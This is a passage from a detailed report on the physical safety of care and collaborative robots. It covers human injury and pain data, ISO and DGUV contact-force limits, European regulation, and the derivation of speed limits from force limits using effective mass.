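where ā is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. The engineer picks the two times, here no more than 36 milliseconds apart, that give the highest result. Because of the exponent, a blow with half the acceleration and the same duration scores less than a fifth as much. A value of 650 corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury.

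At up to 2 m/s, every robot scored in the lowest band, far below 650. Even the largest one, at 3.7 m/s, gave only a 3.6% chance of serious injury. Speed mattered far more than weight. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, more mass adds little because the head is already carried along at about the robot's speed.

The forces in the same tests were about as large as those that break facial bones, so the results do not prove that a two-tonne robot is harmless. The upper jaw breaks at around 660 N, and the DLR team's simulations suggest that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at between 0.5 and 1 m/s. The criterion is based on head acceleration, so its value can stay very low even when a jaw breaks. It also fails to detect milder injuries. In *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, Park, Haddadin and colleagues note that no service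 robot of the time exceeded the criterion's critical values, so it cannot be used to distinguish robots that cause bruises from those that don't.

A robot's weight matters a great deal when the person's head is clamped, for example against a wall, because the head can't move away from the blow. In simulations at 2 m/s, the lightweight arm pressed on a clamped upper jaw with 1.2 kN and the largest robot with 23.6 kN, both enough to break it. At 1 m/s, the lightweight arm stayed just under the breaking force.

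A slow-moving arm can also be dangerous. When it is almost straight, small torques at its joints produce a very large force at its tip, much as a person can hold a door shut with a nearly straight leg. The DLR team calculated that the lightweight arm could slowly crush an upper jaw anywhere in the last 27 cm before full extension. Software that stopped the arm at 5% of its maximum joint torque reduced this range to about 2 cm. The team recommends keeping the arm out of the nearly straight position, which hardly limits ordinary work.

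### What each kind of data can show

| Source | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Where pain begins, how much people differ, and sometimes where bruising begins | Fractures or anything else serious |
| Cadavers | The load that breaks a bone or damages a joint | Pain, swelling, or the effect of tensed muscles |
| Animal tissue | Cuts, grazes and crushing in real skin and muscle | Pain, or the exact strength of human tissue |
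| Dummies | Forces and accelerations, repeatably and at any speed | Injury, unless other data link it to those forces |
| Accident records | Which injuries really happen, and to whom | Usually, the force or pressure that caused them |

*Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* describes tests in which researchers struck 21 cadaver hands, then scanned and dissected them. The tests show when a knuckle fails, but workers will want a robot to stop long before that point. Behrens and colleagues rejected cadaver and animal data for their limits because such experiments often use loads severe enough to kill.

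Dummies depend on the other sources. *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* describes a mechanical forearm for predicting mild bruises and cuts, which its designers checked against a single volunteer. Accident records could in principle supply the missing data on mild injuries and frail people. The insurers' institute searched injury databases for its first limits, but records of mild injuries such as bruises rarely include the force of the contact.

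### People nobody has tested

None of these volunteer studies covers the woman at the breakfast table. The Mainz group tested nobody over 66, the Fraunhofer team accepted nobody over 67, and both took only healthy people. The other three, two Korean and one from Magdeburg, tested only men.

It isn't clear whether the pain threshold rises or falls with age. Muttray and colleagues found a slight rise that may have been due to chance, and thought it could be ignored when setting limits. Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people felt pain sooner. The pain threshold may also be the wrong measure, because skin becomes easier to damage with age. An older person could have an average pain threshold and still bruise or suffer a skin tear at a load that leaves a 30-year-old unmarked.

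Pain can fail to warn patients of injury. Someone with nerve damage may not notice a harmful press, and someone who takes blood thinners may bruise before feeling pain. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or diseases of the nervous system, which is sensible for a trial but leaves out many of the people a care robot would serve. Muttray and colleagues say their results don't readily apply to people who are ill. The bathing benchmark described earlier set its limit at 35% of the published pain thresholds. This is a reasonable precaution, but these studies include no measurements on frail people to check it against.

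The data include no children, and few parents or ethics committees would agree to add them. Smaller gaps come from the focus on factories. The Mainz team skipped the feet because workers wear safety shoes, which people at home do not. It also left out the eyes, the larynx and women's breasts. Some people who enquired about taking part decided against it for fear of pain. The researchers argue that people who work beside robots are probably less anxious than average. However, people who need help with washing may well be more anxious.

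The effect of repeated contact is also unknown. Each volunteer received only a few loads at each point, with pauses between them, but a care robot might hold the same forearm several times a day for years. All 16 bruises in the Mainz tests appeared in the second round or later, which suggests that repetition may matter, but 16 bruises are too few to show how much.

### Pain or injury as the line

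Zanella and colleagues ask whether a safe robot must avoid causing pain or only avoid causing injury, and they leave the question open. In 2009, the institute of the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) accepted minor injury. DGUV now ties the permitted load to either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk at the workplace.

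Pain is a practical basis for limits because researchers can measure it on healthy volunteers without harming them, and because it normally comes before damage. However, it depends on mood, habit and courage, and limits based on it make robots slow. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the view that the onset of pain is unsuitable as a threshold because it restricts robots too much. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that blunt injury begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. In the simple model they use, impact force is proportional to speed, so a limit three times as high would let a robot move three times as fast.

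Little evidence supports that factor of three. One of the studies behind it was a Fraunhofer pilot that, according to *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design*, tested four people at three places on the left arm. In a larger, later study, *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, a little harder each time over several weeks, until a bruise or swelling appeared. They then calculated the load at which one person in four would have such an injury. The existing pain limits were low enough to prevent such an injury at most, but not all, of these places.

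The assumption that a pain limit automatically prevents injury is roughly right for healthy arms but has known exceptions. A doctor can see a bruise whatever the patient's mood, so injury thresholds should vary less between people than pain thresholds do. However, there is far too little data on mild injury to confirm this, and none for the head or chest. Until that changes, pain is the better-founded basis for limits. The 75th percentile looks too high for everyday contact, because few people would keep a robot that hurts them slightly each time it helps them up.

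In rare accidents, whether a small, reversible injury is acceptable depends on who suffers it. A factory worker is trained, insured and free to complain, and BGIA wanted a company doctor to confirm that anyone working beside such a robot was fit to do so. The woman at breakfast is more fragile, but she also gains more. Human carers leave bruises too, and she might gladly accept one a year from a robot in exchange for getting up when she likes. A visiting grandchild would face the risk without benefiting. The woman can decide for herself, but it would be hard to justify making that decision for a person with dementia who can't weigh it up.

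"Rare" must also be defined as a number. Suppose a robot bruises someone once in every thousand times it steadies an arm. A person who needs this help twice a day would be bruised about every 16 months, and there would be one bruise every ten days in a care home with 50 such residents.

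## What the safety standards permit

Engineers who set up a robot beside people usually take contact limits from a standard rather than derive them from pain research. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), gave industry its first international table of such limits. ISO described the field as still developing and said it expected the values to change in later editions.

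In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, replacing the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, without a gripper or a task. Part 2 covers the complete installation and absorbs most of the 2016 specification. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification's contact limits went into Annex M of Part 2 unchanged. The Fraunhofer team had by then proposed much lower pressure limits for some parts of the body, so the fact that ISO kept the old limits is weak evidence that they are right.

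Annex M is "informative", ISO's word for guidance rather than requirements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that power and force limiting itself is a requirement in the main text. The annex with the separation distance formula is "normative", or binding, according to the contents list of the British edition (BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025)). An engineer who wants to comply must therefore use ISO's distance formula but could, in principle, justify other contact limits. Most will presumably use Annex M's table, because its limits are easier to defend than their own.

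### How power and force limiting works

The table applies to power and force limiting, which lets a robot work without a fence. DGUV describes two kinds of protection. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers reduce the load without electronics. Sensors and software monitor the arm's force, so that it stops when it meets resistance, and its speed, so that it can stop in time. They usually also monitor its position, to keep it away from the head and neck.

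DGUV asks for the monitoring to meet performance level d, the second highest of five grades for how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. The 2025 standard lets makers reach that grade with simpler hardware if the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). That limit is about one dangerous failure in 260 years of continuous running, or four a year in a fleet of a thousand robots.

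Under a DGUV rule, testers measuring contact forces may count only limits that the maker has built as safety functions. They must switch off any other limit on force or speed, or else assume the worst case. They therefore cannot count a vision-language-action model's learned habit of moving the robot gently near people. That seems right, since the model might lose this habit after a software update or in an unfamiliar kitchen.

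### The limits for each part of the body

DGUV publishes the full table of values that ISO adopted. This selection shows the limits for a slow press and, with DGUV's multiplier applied, the limits for a short impact.

| Body region | Force, slow press | Peak pressure, slow press | Force, short impact | Peak pressure, short impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | No increase | No increase |
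| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No increase | No increase |
| Neck | 150 N | 140–210 N/cm² | 300 N | 280–420 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N | 240–340 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N | 280 N/cm² |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N | 360–380 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N | 380–600 N/cm² |

Each body region has one force limit, but the pressure limit varies from point to point because the Mainz team measured pain at separate points. A contact has to stay within both limits, and its area determines which one it reaches first. On the back of the weaker hand, the limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm². If the pressure is even, a contact reaches both at once when its area is 140 / 190 = 0.74 cm², a square about 9 mm across. The corner of a gripper is smaller than that, so it reaches the pressure limit first, while a padded forearm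 reaches the force limit first.

The table allows more than enough force to steady the woman's arm at breakfast. Its forearm limit, which is already painful for most people, is about eleven times the median force that older volunteers applied when they leaned on a robot.

The multiplier for short impacts comes from two older publications, one Japanese and one German. DGUV reports that the multipliers in the literature were at least two and usually higher, so it considers a multiplier of two cautious.

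When a robot clamps someone, both columns apply. If it pins the woman's hand to the worktop, the first peak may reach 280 N, but the remaining force must not exceed 140 N. A robot arm that stops and holds her hand there at 200 N breaks the limit, although it is no longer moving. DGUV also requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. If designers can't prevent clamping altogether, DGUV says it should be confined to the person's arms and hands.

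### The head and neck

The skull, forehead and face get no multiplier, so the limit for a brief knock is the same as for a slow press. DGUV tells designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. They may rely on the slow-press limit only if they can't fully guarantee this, and they must then make such contact as rare as possible and measure it. Contact with the eyes or larynx is not permitted.

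The table doubles the neck's force limit to 300 N for a short impact, even though DGUV wants the robot kept away from the neck and the doctors who oversaw the Fraunhofer experiments would not let anyone strike the neck muscle. A designer would be unwise to treat that limit as permission to hit the neck.

A near-ban on head contact is sensible in a factory, where it rules out little useful work, but in care it excludes ordinary tasks such as shaving someone, washing their face or wiping their mouth after a meal. Whoever specifies a robot for these tasks cannot simply take 65 N from the table, because the table comes with an instruction to avoid such contact.

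### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot", though people in the industry still use it. ISO explains in the 2025 text, as published by BSI, that only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative. An application includes the robot, the tool, the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding equipment.

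It is hard to judge the danger from the robot arm alone. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large and harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, and the same arm could carry either. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may fail to add the controls it needs. Conversely, Ferraro and colleagues note that an engineer could hypothetically build a collaborative application around any type of industrial robot.

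Part 1 still makes one distinction based on the arm alone. A Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N. These must be physical limits of the machine that do not depend on software. At full speed, such an arm has about 0.3 J of kinetic energy. Because it can do so little damage, its safety functions need only reach performance level b, two levels below the usual one.

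Ferraro and colleagues say that 50 N is below the pain limits for every part of the body studied. That is true of ISO's force limits, the lowest of which is 65 N, but not of the Mainz team's measurements with its small tip, which caused half the volunteers pain on the chewing muscle at 15 N or less. The class also doesn't account for whatever the arm will later hold, and 50 N is about four times the force that pushed a kitchen knife into pork. Ferraro and colleagues therefore stress that the engineer still has to assess the risks of the whole system.

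Assessing each application separately is harder in a kitchen, because each new object in the gripper arguably creates a new application. DGUV notes that changing the program can alter contact forces, and it calls for new measurements after such a change. A learned model has no fixed task program and may produce a movement that nobody has measured. Someone would have to either assess a whole family of tasks together, with limits that hold for the most hazardous one, or forbid the robot to pick up untested objects.

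### What the limits take for granted

ISO (2025) covers only workplaces where the public has no access and the people present are working adults. It excludes consumer products, service robots, healthcare, and aids for physically impaired people. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform carrying a manipulator. The breakfast robot falls outside the standard for nearly all of these reasons, and the woman's retirement alone would exclude it. The 2016 specification has a similar scope, though ISO added that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere.

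Several of those principles still apply when AI controls the robot. ISO requires the integrator, the company that combines arm, tool and task into a working installation, to carry out a risk assessment, and recommends that the user take part. The integrator has to consider reflexes, misuse, the effects of repeated contact and the chance that the robot drops its load. ISO also ranks the remedies. The first is to remove the hazard through design, for example by rounding off a corner. The second is to limit force or speed, and the third is to use training and warning signs.

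The conditions attached to the limits are harder to apply in a household than the limits themselves. DGUV expects qualified operators, good lighting, a slip-resistant floor and no third person in the work area, and it asks employers to consider the operator's health. It advises against heavy or angular workpieces because their inertia normally pushes the contact over the limits. It also recommends yearly inspections. A household has few of these safeguards, and visitors do not stay out of the work area.

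More fundamentally, the limits were meant to cap the severity of unwanted contact, not to describe good physical help, which may last for minutes and which the person has asked for. DGUV wants contact between people and robots kept to a minimum, and the situations it tells designers to expect are mostly mishaps. A care robot needs a lower limit for intended contact, set by comfort and the task, and a separate limit for accidents. ISO's table, corrected for frailty, could inform the accident limit, but it offers almost nothing for intended contact.

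The limits were also set for fairly blunt objects. DGUV (2019) explains that the pressure limits are for "semi-sharp" surfaces and the force limits for blunt ones. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al.) adds that the pressure limits hold only where a semi-sharp part clamps the body, and that the limits for blunt contact are only preliminary. Neither set comes from tests with blades. Applied literally to a knife point of 0.1 mm², a limit of 190 N/cm² would allow 0.19 N, roughly the weight of four sheets of office paper. This effectively bans contact with the knife point, and it would be clearer to state the ban explicitly.

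### European law

ISO standards are voluntary, but following one can help a manufacturer show that a machine complies with European law. When the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, reports that the EU listed both parts of the 2025 standard on 7 September 2026. A copyright dispute had put the listing in doubt.

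The listing is under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace on 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent hazardous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in a way that suits whether people only share a space with it or interact with it. It gives no limits in newtons, so the numbers will still have to come from standards or from the manufacturer's own evidence.

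Two other provisions are relevant to robots with learned control. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do. The breakfast robot, for example, might have to announce a touch before making it. If a safety function relies on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. This second rule probably would not apply to a robot whose learned model chooses the movements while a conventional safety computer enforces the limits. It might apply to a robot that relies on a neural network to detect people and slow down, although it is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

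### Standards in preparation

Four ISO projects could fill some of the gaps.

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | Final draft registered for formal approval (June 2026) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively keep their balance | Committee draft out for comment (June 2026) |
| ISO 15066-1 | Biomechanical thresholds and data | Approved project, begun in June 2025 (February 2026) |
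| ISO/TR 21260 | Contact with moving parts of machinery in general | Draft technical report (2025) |

The service robot standard is the furthest along and the most relevant to the home. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* reached the final-draft stage in July 2025 and was still there eleven months later. It will replace the 2014 edition.

Which standards project covers a humanoid depends on where the robot works. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that may become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels, but only in industrial workplaces. It would suit a warehouse robot such as Digit 5. A humanoid in a kitchen would come under the service robot standard instead, even though it can fall in the same way. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by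 Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so factories may be using such robots for a year or two before the industrial standard appears.

The project on biomechanical thresholds could change the table. *Collaborative safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the 2016 specification as its predecessor. DGUV has submitted the Fraunhofer measurements to the standards committees for the next revision. If the committees accept them, the pressure limit for the abdomen could fall by almost two-thirds, and many existing installations might exceed it.

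ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* covers machinery more broadly, including closing doors and moving conveyors. It sorts contacts into five groups by type and frequency and gives limits for energy as well as force and pressure. For the mildest group of impacts, the draft limit is 0.18 J per square centimetre. The report covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it gives no limits for the head.

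### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents a criticism of the revised service robot standard by Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The revision covers identifying hazards, assessing risks and different scenarios of use. Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement that would address the complexities of people and robots working together.

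ISO's abstract neither confirms nor refutes this. According to ISO, the draft considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots to formulate safety requirements, and includes additional information on functional safety. The abstract doesn't mention numerical limits, test methods or relationships. These omissions fit Lee's description, but an abstract can leave out a lot, and a standard that considers physical contact may well contain requirements on it. The ISO committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

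The complaint about enforcement seems misdirected, because ISO has no power to enforce anything. Governments decide whether a home robot must meet a standard before anyone can sell it. Lee's complaint about test methods is stronger. ISO does have a document on measuring contact forces, but iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* covers professional use and excludes consumer robots. It allows that the methods could be applied to consumer robots, but does not require their makers to use them.

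Setting limits is the hardest part. A committee can at least start from the volunteer data for bruises and crushed fingers, but it isn't obvious what to measure in a relationship. The woman may come to trust the robot so much that she leans on it when it isn't ready, or she may let it wash her because refusing feels awkward, and no experiment has produced a threshold for either. A committee could still regulate the robot's conduct by requiring it to ask before it touches someone, wait for an answer, and let go when told to. A tester could check all of that without measuring how she feels about the robot.

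## Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot cannot directly set the force of an accidental collision, but it can control its speed beforehand. The 2016 specification for collaborative robots therefore includes a formula for the highest speed at which a robot may hit each part of the body without exceeding the force limit. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella and colleagues rederive this formula from basic physics and criticise some of its uses in the standard and by other researchers.

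### Two masses and a spring

The formula treats a collision as motion along a straight line. The robot is a single mass moving towards the body part, a second mass at rest. A spring between them represents the soft tissue.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m_R | Effective mass of the robot at the point and in the direction of contact |
| m_H | Effective mass of the body part |
| v₀ | Speed of the robot just before contact |
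| v* | Speed that the robot and the body part share when the tissue is most compressed |
| k | Stiffness of the tissue, in newtons per metre of compression |
| x | How far the tissue is compressed |
| F_max | Largest force the specification permits |

When the robot hits the body part, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part forward. The tissue continues to compress while the robot is moving faster than the body part. Compression and force are therefore greatest when both move at the same speed, v*.

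The model assumes that nothing else pushes on either mass, so their total momentum (mass times speed) does not change:

m_R v₀ = (m_R + m_H) v*

The shared speed is therefore v* = m_R v₀ / (m_R + m_H). At that instant, the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The missing energy E is in the spring:

E = ½ m_R v₀² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*²

Putting in the value of v* simplifies this to

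E = ½ μ v₀², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.

A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and holds an energy of ½kx², which equals F²/(2k). At the highest permitted speed, the force just reaches F_max, so

½ μ v_max² = F_max² / (2k)

Solving for the speed gives the formula in the specification:

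v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed. Stiffness has a smaller effect because the speed varies with the inverse of its square root, so tissue that is four times as stiff halves the speed. Zanella and colleagues describe this relationship only as inverse. The lighter of the two masses affects the speed more, because it contributes the larger fraction under the formula's second square root.

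### Speed limits for an 8 kg arm

Suppose the breakfast robot's arm has an effective mass of 8 kg and hits the woman's hand while the hand is free to move. The force limit for a short impact is 280 N, the stiffness is 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and the hand's effective mass is 0.6 kg:

v_max = (280 / √75,000) · √(1/8 + 1/0.6) = 1.02 × 1.34 = 1.37 m/s

If the worktop traps her hand, the hand cannot move away. The model represents this by making m_H infinitely large, so that 1/m_H is zero. The force limit also drops to 140 N, because the robot may go on pressing:

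v_max = (140 / √75,000) · √(1/8) = 0.51 × 0.35 = 0.18 m/s

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's force limits, stiffnesses and masses for 12 body regions. Its values for the hand match those used here, and its force limits agree with DGUV's. The table applies the formula to five of these regions, doubling the force limit for free impacts everywhere except the face.

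| Body region | Force limit, slow press | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.69 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.85 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.26 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

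The robot may hit a free hand twice as fast as the chest, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. The hand is light, so the blow knocks it out of the way, while a 40 kg torso barely moves.

The speed limit for a clamped hand is less than a seventh of the limit for a free hand. Halving the force limit lowers it by a factor of 2, and the hand's inability to move lowers it by a further factor of 3.8. If the robot always let go within half a second, the force limit for the first peak could be 280 N even for a clamped hand, and the speed limit would be 0.36 m/s.

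Moving half a metre takes 0.4 s at 1.37 m/s and 2.8 s at 0.18 m/s. The force limit should probably be lower for a frail person, and the speed limit falls in proportion. At 35% of the force limit, the fraction of pain thresholds used in the bathing benchmark, the robot would need about 8 s to move half a metre towards a hand it might trap.

The speed limit also depends on the robot's information about what it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka arm, a light seven-jointed robot common in laboratories. It could move at an average of 1.74 m/s if it could hit only the abdomen of someone free to step back. Without information about which body part was in the way or whether that part would be trapped, the arm had to slow to 0.10 m/s, the limit for a clamped face.

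### The robot's effective mass

The effective mass usually differs from the robot's weight. A door, for example, is easier to push at its outer edge than near the hinge. An evenly built 12 kg door has an effective mass of 4 kg at its outer edge and 16 kg halfway to the hinge. Pushing the edge straight towards the hinge doesn't move the door at all. A robot arm is like several doors joined end to end, so its effective mass depends on its posture, the point of contact and the direction of the push.

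The specification offers a simple estimate:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

where M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the mass of its tool and whatever it carries. Applied to the door, this gives 6 kg everywhere. That is too strict at the outer edge, where the effective mass is only 4 kg. Halfway to the hinge it is unsafe, because it permits a speed 1.6 times the correct limit for a trapped hand.

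The more exact method calculates the mass from the arm's posture:

1/m_R = uᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ u

In this formula, u is the direction of contact. J, the Jacobian matrix, relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. B, the inertia matrix, describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the current posture. From right to left, Jᵀ converts a 1 N push along u into turning forces at the joints, B⁻¹ converts those into joint accelerations, and J converts these into the acceleration of the contact point. Multiplying by uᵀ keeps only the part along the push. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the result for a 1 N push is 1/m_R.

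For the Franka arm without a tool, the simple rule gives an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective mass in one posture by swinging a 1 kg pendulum into the side of the arm's wrist and dividing the impulse of the blow by the speed the wrist gained. The result was 3.3 kg, close to the 3.6 kg that the paper's posture-based model predicted, so the simple rule's estimate was about two-thirds too high.

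The simple rule lowers the permitted speed more for some body parts than for others. In Zanella and colleagues' calculations for the Franka, it reduced the average permitted speed to 57% of the posture-based value for a free chest, but only to 90% for a free hand. A free hand's limit depends mostly on the hand's small mass, so halving the 8 kg arm's effective mass would raise that limit by only 3%, compared with 41% for a clamped hand.

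The rule can also allow speeds that are too high. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that it leads to forces above the limits when the robot is heavy. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), the force of an impact varied with the arm's height and reach, which a rule that assumes a fixed mass cannot account for. The rule can also underestimate the moving mass of a mobile robot. If a 60 kg humanoid walks forward with its arm held rigid, nearly all of its mass may contribute to an impact at the hand, but the rule gives 30 kg.

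A robot arm's motors add more to its effective mass than their own weight. Most arms use small, fast motors with gears that reduce the output speed. Gears that reduce the speed by a factor N multiply the motor's resistance to acceleration by N². Morgan and colleagues report that collaborative arms often use gear ratios of 80 or more, which multiply this resistance by at least 6,400. They calculate that the added resistance more than doubles the effective mass of such arms. An engineer who leaves it out of the inertia matrix could therefore set the speed limit for a clamped hand more than 40% too high.

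Even the input to the simple rule can be uncertain. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) used 15 kg for a UR10e, a mid-sized collaborative arm. *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022), an article named after the specification, used 10.9 kg for the same model. The two teams started from different figures for its moving mass. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer figures for only one of their four robots.

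A designer can reduce the effective mass by building a lighter arm. Morgan and colleagues' robot, AthenaZero, has low gear ratios and carries some of its motors closer to its body. In the pendulum test, its effective mass was 0.83 kg, a quarter of the Franka's, and the peak force was 124 N, compared with the Franka's 208 N. But its motors overheat if it holds more than about 2 kg for long with its arm fully extended, which could matter for a robot that supports people.

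Software offers a cheaper way to make an arm feel lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield to a push as if it had less mass, and they use the reduced mass to justify a higher speed. Morgan and colleagues object that such a controller can respond only after it has measured the contact force, so the arm's physical mass still determines the initial impact. The model supports their objection, because the force that the 8 kg arm exerts on a free hand peaks after about 4 ms, which leaves the controller almost no time to react. A yielding controller may well reduce the push that follows, but it shouldn't be used to justify a higher speed limit for the initial impact.

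### When the body part cannot move away

The specification deals with clamping by halving the permitted force, but Zanella and colleagues object that it leaves the mass of the body part unchanged. For the 8 kg arm, combining the 140 N limit with a hand mass of 0.6 kg gives a speed limit of 0.68 m/s. If the hand is trapped, the model predicts a force of about 530 N at that speed, nearly four times the permitted force.

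The objection is sound, and it matters most for light body parts. Treating the body part as immovable divides the speed limit by √(1 + m_R/m_H), which is 3.8 for the hand and 1.1 for the chest. Zanella and colleagues attribute the large differences for hands, arms and necks partly to softer tissue, but tissue stiffness does not affect this factor.

A hand may be hard to move even when nothing traps it. If the woman is leaning on the edge of the table, her hand carries part of her weight and cannot recoil freely, so an effective mass of 0.6 kg is too low. The specification similarly gives the thigh an effective mass of 75 kg, a whole body's weight, because a standing person can't pull the leg back.

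The specification's inconsistent definitions are part of the difficulty. According to Kirschner and colleagues, one passage defines quasi-static contact as contact with a body part that cannot move away, while another also requires the pressure to last. If a robot quickly strikes a trapped hand and then backs off, the contact meets only the first definition. An engineer who treated this contact as transient and the hand as free would calculate a speed limit of 1.29 m/s for the Franka arm, while one who treated the hand as immovable would calculate 0.40 m/s. The researchers did not test the higher speed because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N that their measuring device could withstand.

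The researchers tested speeds calculated for an immovable hand, which should have kept the first force peak within 280 N. They measured each robot at two distances from its base.

| Robot | Speed | Peak force, nearer the base | Peak force, further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

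All four robots exceeded the limit nearer the base, where, as with the door, an arm tends to have a higher effective mass. A better mass estimate did not solve the problem. With a posture-based mass of 2.9 kg, the formula allowed the Franka to move at 0.55 m/s, and the force rose to 413 N nearer the base and 347 N further out. The simple rule's overestimate of the mass had masked another error. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of contact, engineers should start from measured forces instead of using the formula.

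ISO defines quasi-static contact as contact in which the body part can be clamped, so the clamped limit applies wherever clamping is possible. In a kitchen full of worktops, chair backs and cupboard doors, a robot would have to use that limit in many places. It could move faster elsewhere only if it could confirm that nothing solid was behind the person's hand.

### Where the energy goes

At 1.37 m/s, the 8 kg arm carries 7.5 J of kinetic energy. When it hits a free hand, the tissue stores only 0.52 J at peak compression. The other 7.0 J remains as kinetic energy in the arm and hand.

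Some researchers nevertheless require all of the robot's kinetic energy to stay below what the tissue can absorb. Zanella and colleagues cite *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) as an example. This requirement would cut the speed limit from 1.37 to 0.36 m/s for a free hand, but only from 0.69 to 0.63 m/s for a free chest.

Zanella and colleagues are right that this misrepresents a free collision, because it is mathematically the same as assuming that the body part cannot move. But the mistake makes the robot slower, not more dangerous, and the requirement is correct wherever clamping is possible. It would be a reasonable default for a robot that cannot tell whether a hand is free, as long as the designer states that assumption and uses the lower force limit if the pressure may last.

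Researchers also disagree about whether bouncing matters. The specification derives its formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework* calls this assumption highly conservative, which suggests that a more realistic one would allow higher speeds. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference because it happens only after the force has peaked. The derivation above confirms this, since it stops at the greatest compression. However, it assumes that the tissue loses no energy before then, whereas real tissue also resists being compressed quickly. In a simple model with a damper beside the spring, slight resistance of this kind lowers the peak force and strong resistance raises it.

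Padding, by contrast, raises the permitted speed because it absorbs energy before the force on the person reaches the limit. Svarny and colleagues add a term for this energy to the formula. Their example pad compresses by 16 mm and has a stiffness of 3 N/mm, so it stores 0.38 J when fully compressed, about three times what a hand stores at 140 N. On the 8 kg arm, it would double the limit for a clamped hand from 0.18 to 0.36 m/s. Much of this benefit depends on the pad being at the point of contact, and padding on the robot's forearm doesn't protect a hand caught by a bare gripper.

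### Contact area

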